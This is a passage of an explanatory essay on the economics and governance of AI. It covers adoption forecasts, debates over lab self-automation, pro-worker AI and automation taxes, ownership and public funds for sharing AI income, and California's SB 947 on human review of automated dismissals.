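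Ding extends this argument to whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which stresses the institutions that spread a technology beyond the leading firms. One of his cases is Japan, which led in semiconductors and consumer electronics in the 1980s. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of the book, explains that the United States still gained more from computers because it had more software engineers and computer scientists to apply them in ordinary businesses. If Ding is right, governments can influence how much their countries gain from AI by training people to apply it, even if those countries can't produce the best model.

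Electricity may be a poor guide to AI in one respect, because a sufficiently capable AI might help a company reorganise, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it. Such an AI might also require less reorganisation. If it could do everything a remote employee does, a manager could give it the former employee's email account and change nothing else in the office. Current tools can't do that, so the analogy fits them better than it fits the systems that appear late in "AI 2027".

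### What current surveys measure

The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI. About 18% said yes in November 2025, and about 22% did at the end of July 2026. The bureau asked the same question both times, so a change of wording can't explain the rise. But a plumber who asks a chatbot to tidy up invoices and a bank that has automated its back office would both answer yes. The figure is also a share of firms, not workers, and most firms are small.

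Economists often use a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S, to describe how a technology spreads. Use grows slowly while few people have the technology, faster in the middle and slowly again near the ceiling. If *p* is the share of firms that use AI and the ceiling is 100%, then

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*r*(*t* − *m*))),

where *r* sets the pace and *m* is the month in which use reaches half of firms. On this curve the logarithm of the odds, ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)], rises by *r* every month. It was −1.516 at 18% and −1.266 at 22%, about eight months later, so

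*r* ≈ (1.516 − 1.266) / 8 ≈ 0.031.

The logarithm is zero at 50%, so the remaining time is 1.266 / 0.031, or about 40 months. Half of American firms would use AI by about the end of 2029.

That date is very sensitive to the figures and assumptions behind it. If the true shares were 17.5% and 22.5%, which is about what rounding allows, the wait would be 32 months. If they were 18.5% and 21.5%, it would be 55 months. A straight line through the original figures gives 56 months. The ceiling is also a guess. With a ceiling of 60%, the wait is about 57 months, and with a ceiling of 45%, the share of firms using AI never reaches half. Two readings can't show which curve is right, because many curves fit any two points.

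The method works better with longer records. Histories indicate that electric motors supplied roughly 5% of American factory power in 1900 and 50% in 1919. A logistic curve through those points reaches about 82% in 1929, close to the actual figure of just under 80%. But those readings were 19 years apart, and an economist in 1900 with eight months of data would have had little basis for predicting the later growth.

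Even if we knew when half of firms would adopt AI, we would know little about when it would change their output. In its August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit did not rise. These are managers' own reports to a firm that sells advice on AI, and a company could save staff time without being able to trace the benefit to its profits. Still, this is what one would expect if companies were adding AI without reorganizing their work, as factories once did with electric motors.

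There is a similar gap in software, even though programmers were early and enthusiastic users of AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan. Writing code may no longer be the slowest part of the job, since someone still has to decide what to build and check that it works. Demand for new apps is also limited. Some of the extra code may be useful without ever being released, but the result shows that coding activity is a poor measure of what reaches the public.

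### A laboratory can be its own customer

All of this evidence concerns the wider economy, but the scenarios that worry people most may not depend on widespread adoption. The research speed-up in "AI 2027" requires adoption at only one company, OpenBrain, whose staff understand the technology unusually well and have strong reasons to use it.

AI developers report that they already use AI heavily in their own work. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its systems in May 2026. In September it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The surveys of ordinary firms show no sign of such a rapid increase.

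But a large share of code doesn't necessarily mean a large increase in the speed of research. Suppose coding takes up a fraction *f* of the time a research project needs, and AI makes coding *s* times as fast. The whole project then goes

1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*]

times as fast. If *f* is 0.4 and *s* is 10, the project goes only about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise this only to 1.7, because the other 60% of the work would take as long as before.

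The same formula shows how the pace could change abruptly. If AI did 90% of the work instantly, research would go 10 times as fast, and at 99% it would go 100 times as fast. Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks, so a long period of modest gains is weak evidence that the gains will stay modest. (Experiments that take a fixed amount of time would set a limit, however clever the AI.)

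Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would lead to superintelligence. They argue in their guide that many of the limits on powerful AI lie outside the system, so an AI can't overcome them by improving its own design. It would need to learn from real use, and companies and regulators restrict how fast that can happen. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on their argument, gives the example of Waymo's driverless taxis, which crowded into a parking lot at night and honked at one another. Developers discover this kind of fault by putting cars on the road.

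This argument is good for taxis but weaker for AI research itself. A programmer can test code in seconds, and a laboratory can try a new training method without permission from a hospital or a transport authority. The experiments still need chips and electricity, which could slow the research a lot. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each system designs a better successor.

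*AI Is Not Normal Technology* raises a related objection, that gradual early effects don't make AI continuous with past technologies. The logic seems right. Slow adoption in offices shows that most employers haven't reorganised around current tools, but adoption would look about as slow in the year before a laboratory automated its research.

### How hard the world is to change

Even if AI research accelerated enormously, it would still take time to turn better AI into medicines, power stations or weapons. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, argues that people have studied how fast AI might improve far more carefully than how hard particular technologies are to build. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that automating AI research would soon produce systems well beyond human experts. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra and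 others also expect such systems to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two, but Epoch AI sees little work on whether that is realistic.

It proposes that researchers choose a technology, define it concretely, and state their assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control. The researchers would then estimate how much time or what resources those workers would need. For example, Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour, and found that it could double in size on a timescale of weeks. This is the only public example Epoch AI could think of.

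Epoch AI estimates what a billion AIs could do if each were about as good as a top human expert. This is its answer to the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would invent. If the billion AIs could build a technology within a few years, more intelligent ones presumably could too. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to build a technology that they couldn't build in that time would have to explain what the greater intelligence would add.

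Epoch AI also cites historical successes. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Epoch AI concedes that it picked favourable examples. These examples show only that a calculation can identify a feasible design, and Tsiolkovsky's calculation gave no date.

The proposal should also cover permission and cooperation, because a feasible design can go unused without them. A drug trial that follows patients for two years cannot be shortened unless a regulator accepts other evidence. How quickly AI could cure a disease would depend partly on what the regulator accepts, an institutional choice that an engineering estimate would leave out. But the developer of a secret weapon may need nobody's permission, so an engineering estimate could cover most of what determines how soon it is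 used.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) sets out what proponents of the two best-known visions of AI's future agree on. At a workshop in July 2025, they looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work together at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people can do, but faster and cheaper. Until then, they expect workers who lose a task to AI to move to other tasks, and industries to hand over work gradually.

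They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if someone built and deployed it within ten years. They disagree about whether that will happen. The three "AI 2027" authors gave median dates for strong AGI between 2030 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will still outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years, because they don't think a laboratory can create strong AGI without a long period of feedback from the world. (The "AI 2027" authors add that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI.)

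"AI 2027" predicted gradual adoption at this stage, as did Narayanan and Kapoor, so adoption surveys do little to settle their dispute. Evidence about how much laboratories can achieve without outside feedback would be more useful. If a model trained almost entirely inside a company proved as dependable as experienced staff in unfamiliar workplaces, that would count heavily against Narayanan and Kapoor. If models kept improving on tests but needed years of adjustment in every new industry, that would count against "AI 2027".

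### Which outcomes slow adoption leaves open

Slow adoption helps more when more people have to use AI before an outcome occurs. Mass unemployment, for example, requires a very large number of employers to change how they work. If that takes 20 years, unions and legislators can watch what happens in the first industries and change the rules for the rest. Similarly, a bad experience with AI in one city's schools or hospitals can serve as a warning to other cities. For outcomes like these, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the many decisions between a capability and its effects give people chances to intervene.

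That chain is much shorter when a few users are enough. One laboratory could use AI to build a far more capable successor, and one criminal group could use it to attack a power grid. A 22% adoption rate among American firms would not prevent either. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, although an army can also order its units to adopt a technology. They argue that AI's benefits and risks come from deploying it, but a company that runs a model to do its own research is already using it, and that use involves no customers who could complain or leave.

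In their joint statement, all the authors agree that rapid, secret improvement in AI would be dangerous, and that developers should disclose their systems' capabilities and safety incidents. They also favour spreading useful AI through the economy, partly because defenders can use it to respond to threats such as cyberattacks. The two recommendations fit together because fewer people can notice a problem or respond to it when a laboratory's AI is far ahead of what everyone else uses.

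Slow adoption can still lead to a fixed outcome. American factories took over 40 years to electrify, but hardly any now run on steam engines and belts. Extra time helps people influence the result only if they have a way to do so, such as a vote on how to regulate electricity companies, and even then competition may eventually push them to adopt the technology.

Slow average adoption can also hide large differences between firms. If big companies learn to use AI well while their smaller competitors wait, they may buy those competitors or drive them out of business long before most firms have adopted AI. National figures would still show gradual adoption, but a few owners might control much of the industry by the time a legislature acted.

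## How ownership and incentives divide the gains from AI

If a few companies learn to use AI long before everyone else, much of the money it makes will go to their owners. Ownership determines who receives the income from existing technology, but which technology people build depends more on what is profitable. AI could therefore replace most of a country's workers even if many people own it, and it could raise wages even if a handful of investors take the profits.

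### Machines that replace skills and machines that create work

Three MIT economists, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, treat a job as a collection of tasks, each of which an employer can give to a person or a machine. They sort technologies by how each one changes that division, and by what happens to labour's share, the part of income that goes to people for their work:

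| What the technology does | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps workers with tasks they already do | An electric cable stripper | May rise or fall | Hardly changes |
| Improves a machine already in use | A faster cable stripper | May rise or fall | Hardly changes |
| Automates a task | A robot that installs cable | Falls | Falls |
| Lets less expert people do experts' tasks | A blood oximeter | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | May rise or fall |
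| Creates new tasks | Fibre-optic networks | Rises | Rises |

Better tools don't always raise pay. If electricians can install cable twice as fast but customers want only a little more of it, the price of the work falls, and electricians' wages may fall too. The effect of automation on pay also depends on which tasks it removes. American screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them typing, but resisted AI in their 2023 strike because it threatened the skill they are paid for.

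Only new tasks reliably help workers, and there have been many. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in specialities that did not exist in 1940. But new work isn't always well paid. Amazon created over 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, and these jobs paid little because the skills they required were common or quick to learn.

Designers can often choose between these types. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI systems for aircraft mechanics. One guides an untrained person through each repair, one helps a trained mechanic diagnose rare faults, and one teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft. An airline might want either of the first two to keep its planes flying, but the first would make a mechanic's training nearly worthless.

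In *WTF is pro-worker AI?*, the economist Joshua Gans writes that he doesn't know what pro-worker AI is and doubts, after reading the paper, that anyone does. He has a point about the cases in the middle. The diagnostic tool helps junior mechanics partly by letting them compete with senior ones, as its inventors admit, so a grant officer would struggle to say in advance whether it was "pro-worker". The difference between removing tasks and adding them is clearer, and it seems to matter in practice. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) attribute the slower growth of American employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement of workers, fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth.

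In this framework, new tasks help workers only while people can do them better or more cheaply than machines, a limit that matters more for AI than for earlier machines. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that artificial general intelligence is close. They argue that AI is often too unreliable to work alone but still useful as an assistant, much as a stethoscope helps a doctor without being infallible. Their argument applies to AI with today's weaknesses. If AI could learn the new jobs too, as the objection to retraining plans supposes, people would need a claim on the income from AI that didn't depend on their work.

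### What makes automation pay

Taxes are one reason firms may automate more than is good for the economy. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5–33.5%, while the rate on software and equipment was about 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform.

Suppose a worker costs an employer 100, of which 30 is tax, and a machine for the same job costs 90, of which 5 is tax. The employer saves 10 by buying the machine. Without the taxes, the worker costs 70 and the machine 85. If the worker's time is worth 70 in its next best use, automating the job wastes 15. The government loses 25 in revenue, which is more than the employer gains.

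High wages can have the same effect. A firm with a very profitable product may have to pay 100 to specialists who would earn 70 elsewhere, because it can't easily replace them. A machine that costs 85 would then save the firm money but still be a poor use of resources. Managers fighting a union have a further reason to buy it. Some technologies also change who gets the income without producing much more of it. A call-centre company in Colombia has used AI to watch staff through cameras in their homes and report them for eating at their desks. Managers who can enforce effort this way have less need to pay extra to win goodwill.

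The tax paper proposes an "automation tax" as a remedy. The paper ranks tasks from those that machines do much better to those that people do much better. Firms automate up to the point in this ranking where machines barely save them money, so discouraging automation of the last few tasks keeps people in work and reduces output only slightly. With other taxes unchanged, the estimated best automation tax is 10.15%, which means that a firm would automate a task only if that cut its costs by more than 10.15%. Employment would rise by 1.14% and labour's share of income by 1.93 percentage points. An ordinary tax on capital is less targeted because it also discourages firms from improving machines in jobs that no person would do anyway.

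These gains are modest and were calculated before anyone used generative AI at work. The tax also requires officials to distinguish software that replaces staff from software that upgrades other software, and a single AI model may do both. Two policy organisations reject the idea more broadly. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* argues that a cashier replaced by a self-checkout machine is free to do other productive work. That depends on whether another job is available at similar pay, which is more likely when automation is slow. ITIF's *How MIT's Work of the Future Project Gets It Wrong* (2020) disputes the comparison of tax rates and predicts that more expensive machinery would slow wage growth.

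Developers have their own incentives to build tools for automation. If the largest AI companies make their money from automation, a start-up that hopes to sell to them or be bought by them will tend to build such tools too. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend stricter scrutiny of mergers for this reason. They also attribute the focus on automation partly to a belief among AI researchers that the field's highest goal is to build machines that outperform people at everything. A developer who expects such machines within three years has little reason to spend five years building a better assistant for electricians.

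Governments can counter this with research grants and purchases. The US government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024. In 2023 public insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion of the country's $4.9 trillion health bill, so officials could favour tools that extend what nurses can do by choosing what to pay for. Congress used similar influence in 2009, when it offered hospitals money to adopt electronic records and set penalties for those that didn't. The share of hospitals with such records rose from about 10% to nearly all within a decade. But hospitals received the money for adopting the records, regardless of the effect on their staff's jobs. The case is therefore good evidence that a big buyer can speed up a technology, but weaker evidence that it can choose one that suits workers.

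### When British wages fell behind

Optimists about automation often say that the Industrial Revolution eventually made workers richer. British workers may have waited a long time for those gains, though economic historians disagree about how long and why.

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, reports that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. He named the lag after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845.

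In Allen's explanation, the new machines made capital more valuable, and the rate of profit rose from near 10% to over 20%. Capitalists saved part of their profits and bought more machines, so on this view the inequality helped pay for the country's factories. By the middle of the century they had accumulated as much capital as the new technology required, and from then on wages rose with productivity.

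Other historians give politics and luck a larger role. Bad harvests and the Napoleonic Wars made food expensive, and the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain, helped keep it expensive until 1846. Allen treats these as incidental because his model reproduces the two phases without them, but that isn't a strong reason, since two explanations can both fit the same sixty years. He has better grounds for rejecting the theory that surplus farm workers held wages down. Only 36% of the British workforce was in agriculture in 1801, about half the share in the poor countries for which the economist Arthur Lewis devised that theory.

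Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, doubts that capitalists took much from workers. Using newer data, he finds that output per worker rose only about 16% between 1770 and 1820, and real wages about 12%. The gap then widened but was small again by 1850. He adds that the period's rapid population growth would have cut wages by about a quarter in earlier times.

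Much of the dispute is about which prices to use. Workers bought bread, while British factories made cotton cloth, which was quickly getting cheaper. Wages therefore rose more relative to the prices of what the country produced than to the prices of what workers consumed. Crafts argues that labour's share should be calculated from the prices of what the country produced, and by that measure it rose from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860. Allen estimates that it fell to 44.4%. Profits did take a larger share over the period, but in Crafts's figures the gain came mainly from landowners' share. The wage figures are also uncertain. Two recent estimates put the rise in real wages between 1780 and 1840 at 35% and 46.5%, which would mean wages lagged little or not at all, though Crafts sees no good reason to prefer these estimates.

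An article in Social Europe credits labour laws, public education and social insurance with spreading the gains from industrialisation. The dates only partly support this. British wages began to catch up in the 1840s, when Parliament was limiting factory hours, but it didn't make schooling compulsory until 1880 or introduce national insurance until 1911. Those institutions may better explain why the gains later reached children and the sick than why wages began to rise.

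If Allen is right, the recovery is also less reassuring about AI than it seems. More capital raised wages because the machines needed people to run them. Adding more AI wouldn't raise wages in this way if the AI could run itself.

### A hundred people and their machines

A small example shows how much ownership can matter. A hundred people produce 100 units of income a year. Wages make up 60 units, shared equally, so each person earns 0.6. The other 40 go to the ten people who own all the capital, so each of them receives 4 on top of their wage.

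Suppose AI doubles an economy's output from 100 to 200 and cuts total wages from 60 to 40. The income of capital owners then rises from 40 to 160. If ownership stays the same, everyone else's income falls by a third even though output has doubled.

Now suppose a public fund has held half the capital from the start and pays its income equally to all hundred people. The fund's income rises from 20 before AI to 80 afterwards, so its payment to each person rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

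| Income per person | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Non-owner, private ownership | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Owner, private ownership | 4.6 | 16.4 |
| Non-owner, fund holds half | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Owner, fund holds half | 2.8 | 9.2 |

The technology and wages are the same in both cases, but the fund turns a loss for ninety people into a gain. Owners also more than triple their income. Inequality still rises, because the ninety people's share of all income falls from 72% to 54%.

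A much smaller fund can still prevent a loss. If the fund holds a fraction *s* of the capital, AI changes a non-owner's income from 0.6 + 0.4*s* to 0.4 + 1.6*s*, which is an increase if *s* is more than one sixth. If the government creates the fund only after AI arrives, one eighth of the capital is enough to bring non-owners' income back to 0.6.

In reality many people own some shares through a pension, and AI may not cut wages. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, a third of organisations expect AI to reduce their workforce within a year, but large job losses haven't yet appeared in overall employment figures. The example also assumes that output reaches 200 whoever owns the capital, and that the fund got its half for free. If a government buys shares once investors expect an AI boom, the market price will already include the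 profits they expect.

### Who owns frontier AI now

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models that Stanford HAI counts for 2025, or 91.6%. Universities produced one on their own and five jointly with companies. OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, together 44% of the total. The United States produced 50 and China 30.

These counts come from a database that Epoch AI compiles by hand and that doesn't cover every model. They also measure the number of models, not revenue, so they are a rough guide to who earns the money. A company with one very profitable model would rank below a company with five that nobody pays for. How developers release models also affects who gains. Developers offered 45 of the 95 models through an API, an online connection that lets them charge for each use. When a developer lets anyone download a model, more of the benefit goes to users and to rival firms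 that run it more cheaply.

Owning shares in these companies is a different matter from working at them or using their products. Anyone with a broad pension fund probably owns a sliver of Google's parent company. OpenAI's shares don't trade on an exchange. When it reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27%, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation about 26%, and employees and other investors the rest. (A later section covers the ownership of data centres and power supply.)

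### Ways to share the income

Alaska's public oil fund is the closest real case to the fund in the example, because it has paid residents an equal dividend every year since 1982. Residents can't count on the size of the payment, which was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. State law contains a formula for it, but since 2016 politicians have set the amount each year and used much of the money for the state budget.

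Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a similar fund for AI in 2021. Large American companies would pay an annual tax of 2.5% of their market value in shares, landowners would pay a matching tax in cash, and adult citizens would receive the proceeds. If nobody sold the shares, the public would own an eighth of those companies in five to six years and half in about 27. But poorer people would sell their shares to richer people, so a fund that kept the shares and paid out only the income would spread ownership more durably. Congress has not adopted the plan.

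A windfall commitment shares AI profits through a company's promise instead of a tax. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020 that AI developers sign a binding agreement to give away part of any profits above some enormous level, such as 1% of the world's output. The main reason to ask early is that the promise costs a company little while such profits seem unlikely. No leading developer is known to have signed one. OpenAI came closest with a 2019 rule that limited its first investors to 100 times their money and left anything beyond that to its non-profit. It dropped the limit in its 2025 reorganisation and gave the non-profit an ordinary shareholding instead. The new arrangement gives the non-profit more if profits are large but much less if they are astronomical, which is the case the limit was meant to cover.

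Employee ownership helps only the people who work at companies that profit from AI. OpenAI's few thousand employees hold valuable shares, but an employee of a translation agency that closes because of ChatGPT gets nothing. In 1976, Sweden's unions proposed a broader plan, in which larger companies would issue new shares worth a fifth of their yearly profits to funds that the unions controlled. Parliament set up a much weaker version that began in 1984, and a new government abolished it after the 1991 election.

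Governments can also buy shares in companies directly. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chip-maker Intel, largely in return for grants it had already awarded. Any gain from the shares goes to the Treasury rather than to citizens as a dividend, so how much the public benefits depends on how Congress spends the money. Still, the purchase makes it harder to claim that American politics rules out public ownership.

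American taxes on capital have fallen, although Acemoglu and colleagues recommend raising them. They calculated that the best rates would be 18.22% on labour and 26.65% on capital. In July 2025 Congress made permanent a rule that lets firms deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable income in the year they buy it.

Publicly owned AI would affect prices more than dividends, because people could use it at cost and private developers would have to compete with it. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released one such model, Apertus, in September 2025, and anyone can inspect its training data and code. It was less capable than the best commercial models. California passed a law the same month to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The planners' report is due by January 2027, and the legislature would have to approve money for construction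 separately.

### Capital that leaves, shrinks or fights back

AI companies may leave a country that taxes them heavily. American evidence suggests that this danger is real but limited. The tax paper cites a study by Suárez Serrato and Zidar of local differences in business tax, which found that workers bore about 35% of the cost through lower pay and fewer opportunities, while others, such as the owners of firms, bore the rest. Companies can move between American counties far more easily than between countries, though an AI company that sells over the internet may be able to move abroad fairly easily too.

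Countries can reduce this problem by acting together, but the recent record is mixed. More than 130 agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinationals, and in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American groups from its main cross-border rules. A government could also own shares in AI companies. This is harder for companies to escape than a local tax, because a shareholder gets the same part of the profits wherever the company puts its computers. Norway's oil fund invests only abroad and owns around 1.5% of the world's listed shares. A country with no AI industry could set up a similar fund, but Norway's buys mostly listed companies, so it largely misses the profits of those that stay private.

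Redistribution may also discourage people from investing. BloombergQuint's *To Protect Good Jobs, End Tax Breaks for Job-Killing Technology* gives the usual argument for taxing capital lightly, that its supply reacts strongly to tax while the supply of labour reacts less. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that the two react about equally. Most studies they cite find that investment changes by 0.5–1% for each 1% change in what firms keep after tax. Raising the tax rate on capital from 5% to 26.65% cuts what firms keep by 23%, which implies that investment would fall by roughly 12–23%. The economists caution that such studies compare firms and don't measure how much people save over decades, which matters more for the country as a whole.

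One result in their own survey of the evidence weakens their argument. Counties that benefited more from generous tax write-offs for equipment gained 2% in employment relative to those that benefited less, and wages didn't change. At least in that case, cheaper machines seem to have created more jobs than they destroyed. But the finding predates current AI, and some of the jobs may have come from neighbouring counties.

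In the hundred-person example, a non-owner receives 0.6% of all output after AI with the fund, and 0.2% without it. If those proportions held, the fund could reduce output from 200 to about 67 before non-owners did worse than under private ownership. A lasting effect on growth is more serious because it compounds. If the fund lowered annual growth by 2 percentage points, non-owners would be worse off after ln 3 / 0.02, or about 55 years. If it lowered growth by 20 points, they would be worse off after about five and a half years. So the faster AI makes an economy grow, the more it matters to choose forms of sharing that don't slow investment, such as a fund that holds shares but doesn't interfere with management.

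The owners may block the policy. In the example, creating the fund after AI arrives costs each of the ten owners 7.2 a year and gives each of the ninety others 0.8. Each owner therefore has nine times as much at stake, and has the money to pay lobbyists. In Sweden, business owners campaigned hard against the wage-earner funds, and tens of thousands of people marched in Stockholm in October 1983 to oppose the funds. American AI investors are already organised. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry.

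Voters outnumber owners, and Sweden's owners did not stop the funds from starting, although they got them weakened and then abolished. Owners would have less reason to resist if the same fund were created before AI arrives, because it would cost each of them only 1.8 a year. This holds only if they don't expect the boom, and the owners of AI companies are the most likely to expect it. A later section discusses whether a state that no longer needed its workers would keep sharing the gains.

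## Who may decide with AI and who may refuse it

A person who owns no part of an AI company may still have some say over AI, because laws and contracts can limit what owners and managers do with it. Authority here means the power to make a decision that binds other people, or to hand that decision to a machine. A right allows a person to demand, contest or refuse something, whatever the decision-maker prefers. For example, an employer has the authority to dismiss staff, but an employee on protected medical leave has a right not to be dismissed for taking it.

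A model's capabilities don't determine who may use it to make decisions or who may refuse it. Software that spots absent workers has the same capability whether or not a manager has to read its output before anyone loses a job.

### One model and three rules for dismissal

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* describes how software that reads timecards and flags people who miss too much work could go wrong. The software might identify someone as a chronic absentee when her personnel file shows that she is on protected leave.

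If the software may decide alone, the company dismisses all 100 people, 20 of them wrongly. If a manager must decide and notices half of the mistakes, ten people lose their jobs wrongly. If those people can also appeal to somebody with the power to reinstate them, and half of them succeed, the number falls to five. In general, if the software makes *E* mistakes, the reviewer catches a share *d* of them, and a share *a* of the remaining victims win an appeal, the number of wrongful dismissals is

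*E*(1 − *d*)(1 − *a*).

Changing the rules therefore helps these workers as much as cutting the software's mistakes by three quarters.

An appeal lets a worker present facts her manager may not know, such as that the payroll office recorded her leave under the wrong code. But she may go months without pay while she waits for a decision, and she can't contest the software's output if nobody tells her about it.

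Versions of all three rules exist. In most American states, employers may dismiss people for almost any reason that isn't discriminatory or otherwise illegal, so general employment law allows them to let software decide. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone if they seriously affect someone. Where the law allows such decisions under a contract or with consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. California has now adopted a rule close to the middle one.

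### What California enacted

On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. From July 2027, a California employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). An employer that relies on one "primarily" must have a person corroborate the output, and can't use the output if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must then tell the employee in writing that it relied on software and that a person checked the result. The employee can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

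The act gives employees nobody to appeal to. The notice has to name a person they can contact for more information, but that person doesn't have to reconsider the decision. Employees also can't sue directly under the act, although National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* expects that some may try through a separate law that lets workers enforce the state's labour code. Otherwise, the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the act. One provision does help workers a lot. Once someone shows that an employer used such a system in the decision, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules or didn't rely primarily on the software.

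In October 2025, Newsom had vetoed a broader bill that also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*). He called it "overly broad" and objected to requiring businesses to send notices even about harmless tools (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*).

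Legislators then narrowed the new bill. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) records that earlier versions would have let workers sue for damages and obtain a copy of their own data for the past 12 months. Those versions also covered "deactivation", meaning cutting a driver or courier off from an app. A committee analysis by the California Legislature shows that the bill once required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation".

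Losing that investigation probably matters most. Under the final text, a reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data the system used. A manager who checks the flag against the timecards will find that the absences were real, and she may never open the file that explains them. In the example, *d* could be close to zero even at a company that fully complies with the law.

Newsom signed two related laws in the same session. AB 1883 bans employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems, with an exception for safety. SB 951 covers mass layoffs caused by automation. The employer's layoff notice must state which jobs the technology is taking over and carry the words "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top, but the law gives workers no right to refuse the change. Together, the three laws limit how Californian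 employers may use AI to judge their staff but do little to stop them from replacing staff with AI.

### When approval is a formality

Human review changes outcomes only if the reviewer sometimes disagrees with the machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested whether 27 radiologists would do so. The radiologists assigned mammograms to standard diagnostic categories using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

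The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rates were 82% and 46%. If managers caught mistakes as often as these radiologists did, 11 to 16 of the 20 wrongly flagged workers would still lose their jobs.

Managers may behave differently from the radiologists, since they may know the people they are judging. The radiologists also had a reason to trust the later suggestions, because the early ones were correct. But good software gives managers the same reason. If a system is right 99 times out of 100, somebody who approves everything will also be right 99 times out of 100, and careful checking will feel like a waste of time. So as AI improves, legally required human approval may involve less actual checking, even if the law doesn't change.

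In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for drivers whom Uber had dismissed on suspicion of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. The drivers could make this argument because European law gave them a right to contest the decision. A Californian employee in the same position would have to persuade an official to take up the case, or find another law to sue under.

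Audit requirements have a similar weakness. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, found audits on the websites of only 18 of 391 employers. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because an employer largely decides for itself whether its tool affects hiring enough to be covered. SB 947 has the same gap, since it doesn't define "primarily".

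A regulator could test how well human reviewers check the software by copying the mammography experiment. It would insert some incorrect flags into the system and count how many the reviewers caught. SB 947 doesn't require this test, or even a record of how often reviewers disagree with the software.

### What the screenwriters won

Workers can also gain authority over AI by bargaining for it. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, struck against the Hollywood studios for 148 days and won terms that its *Know Your Rights* (2026) sets out. A writer may use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't require it, so either side can refuse. The company must disclose any AI-generated material it gives a writer. It also can't hand her an AI-generated screenplay and pay her only for a rewrite, because the agreement treats her as the first writer. That rule removes much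 of what a studio could save by generating the first draft.

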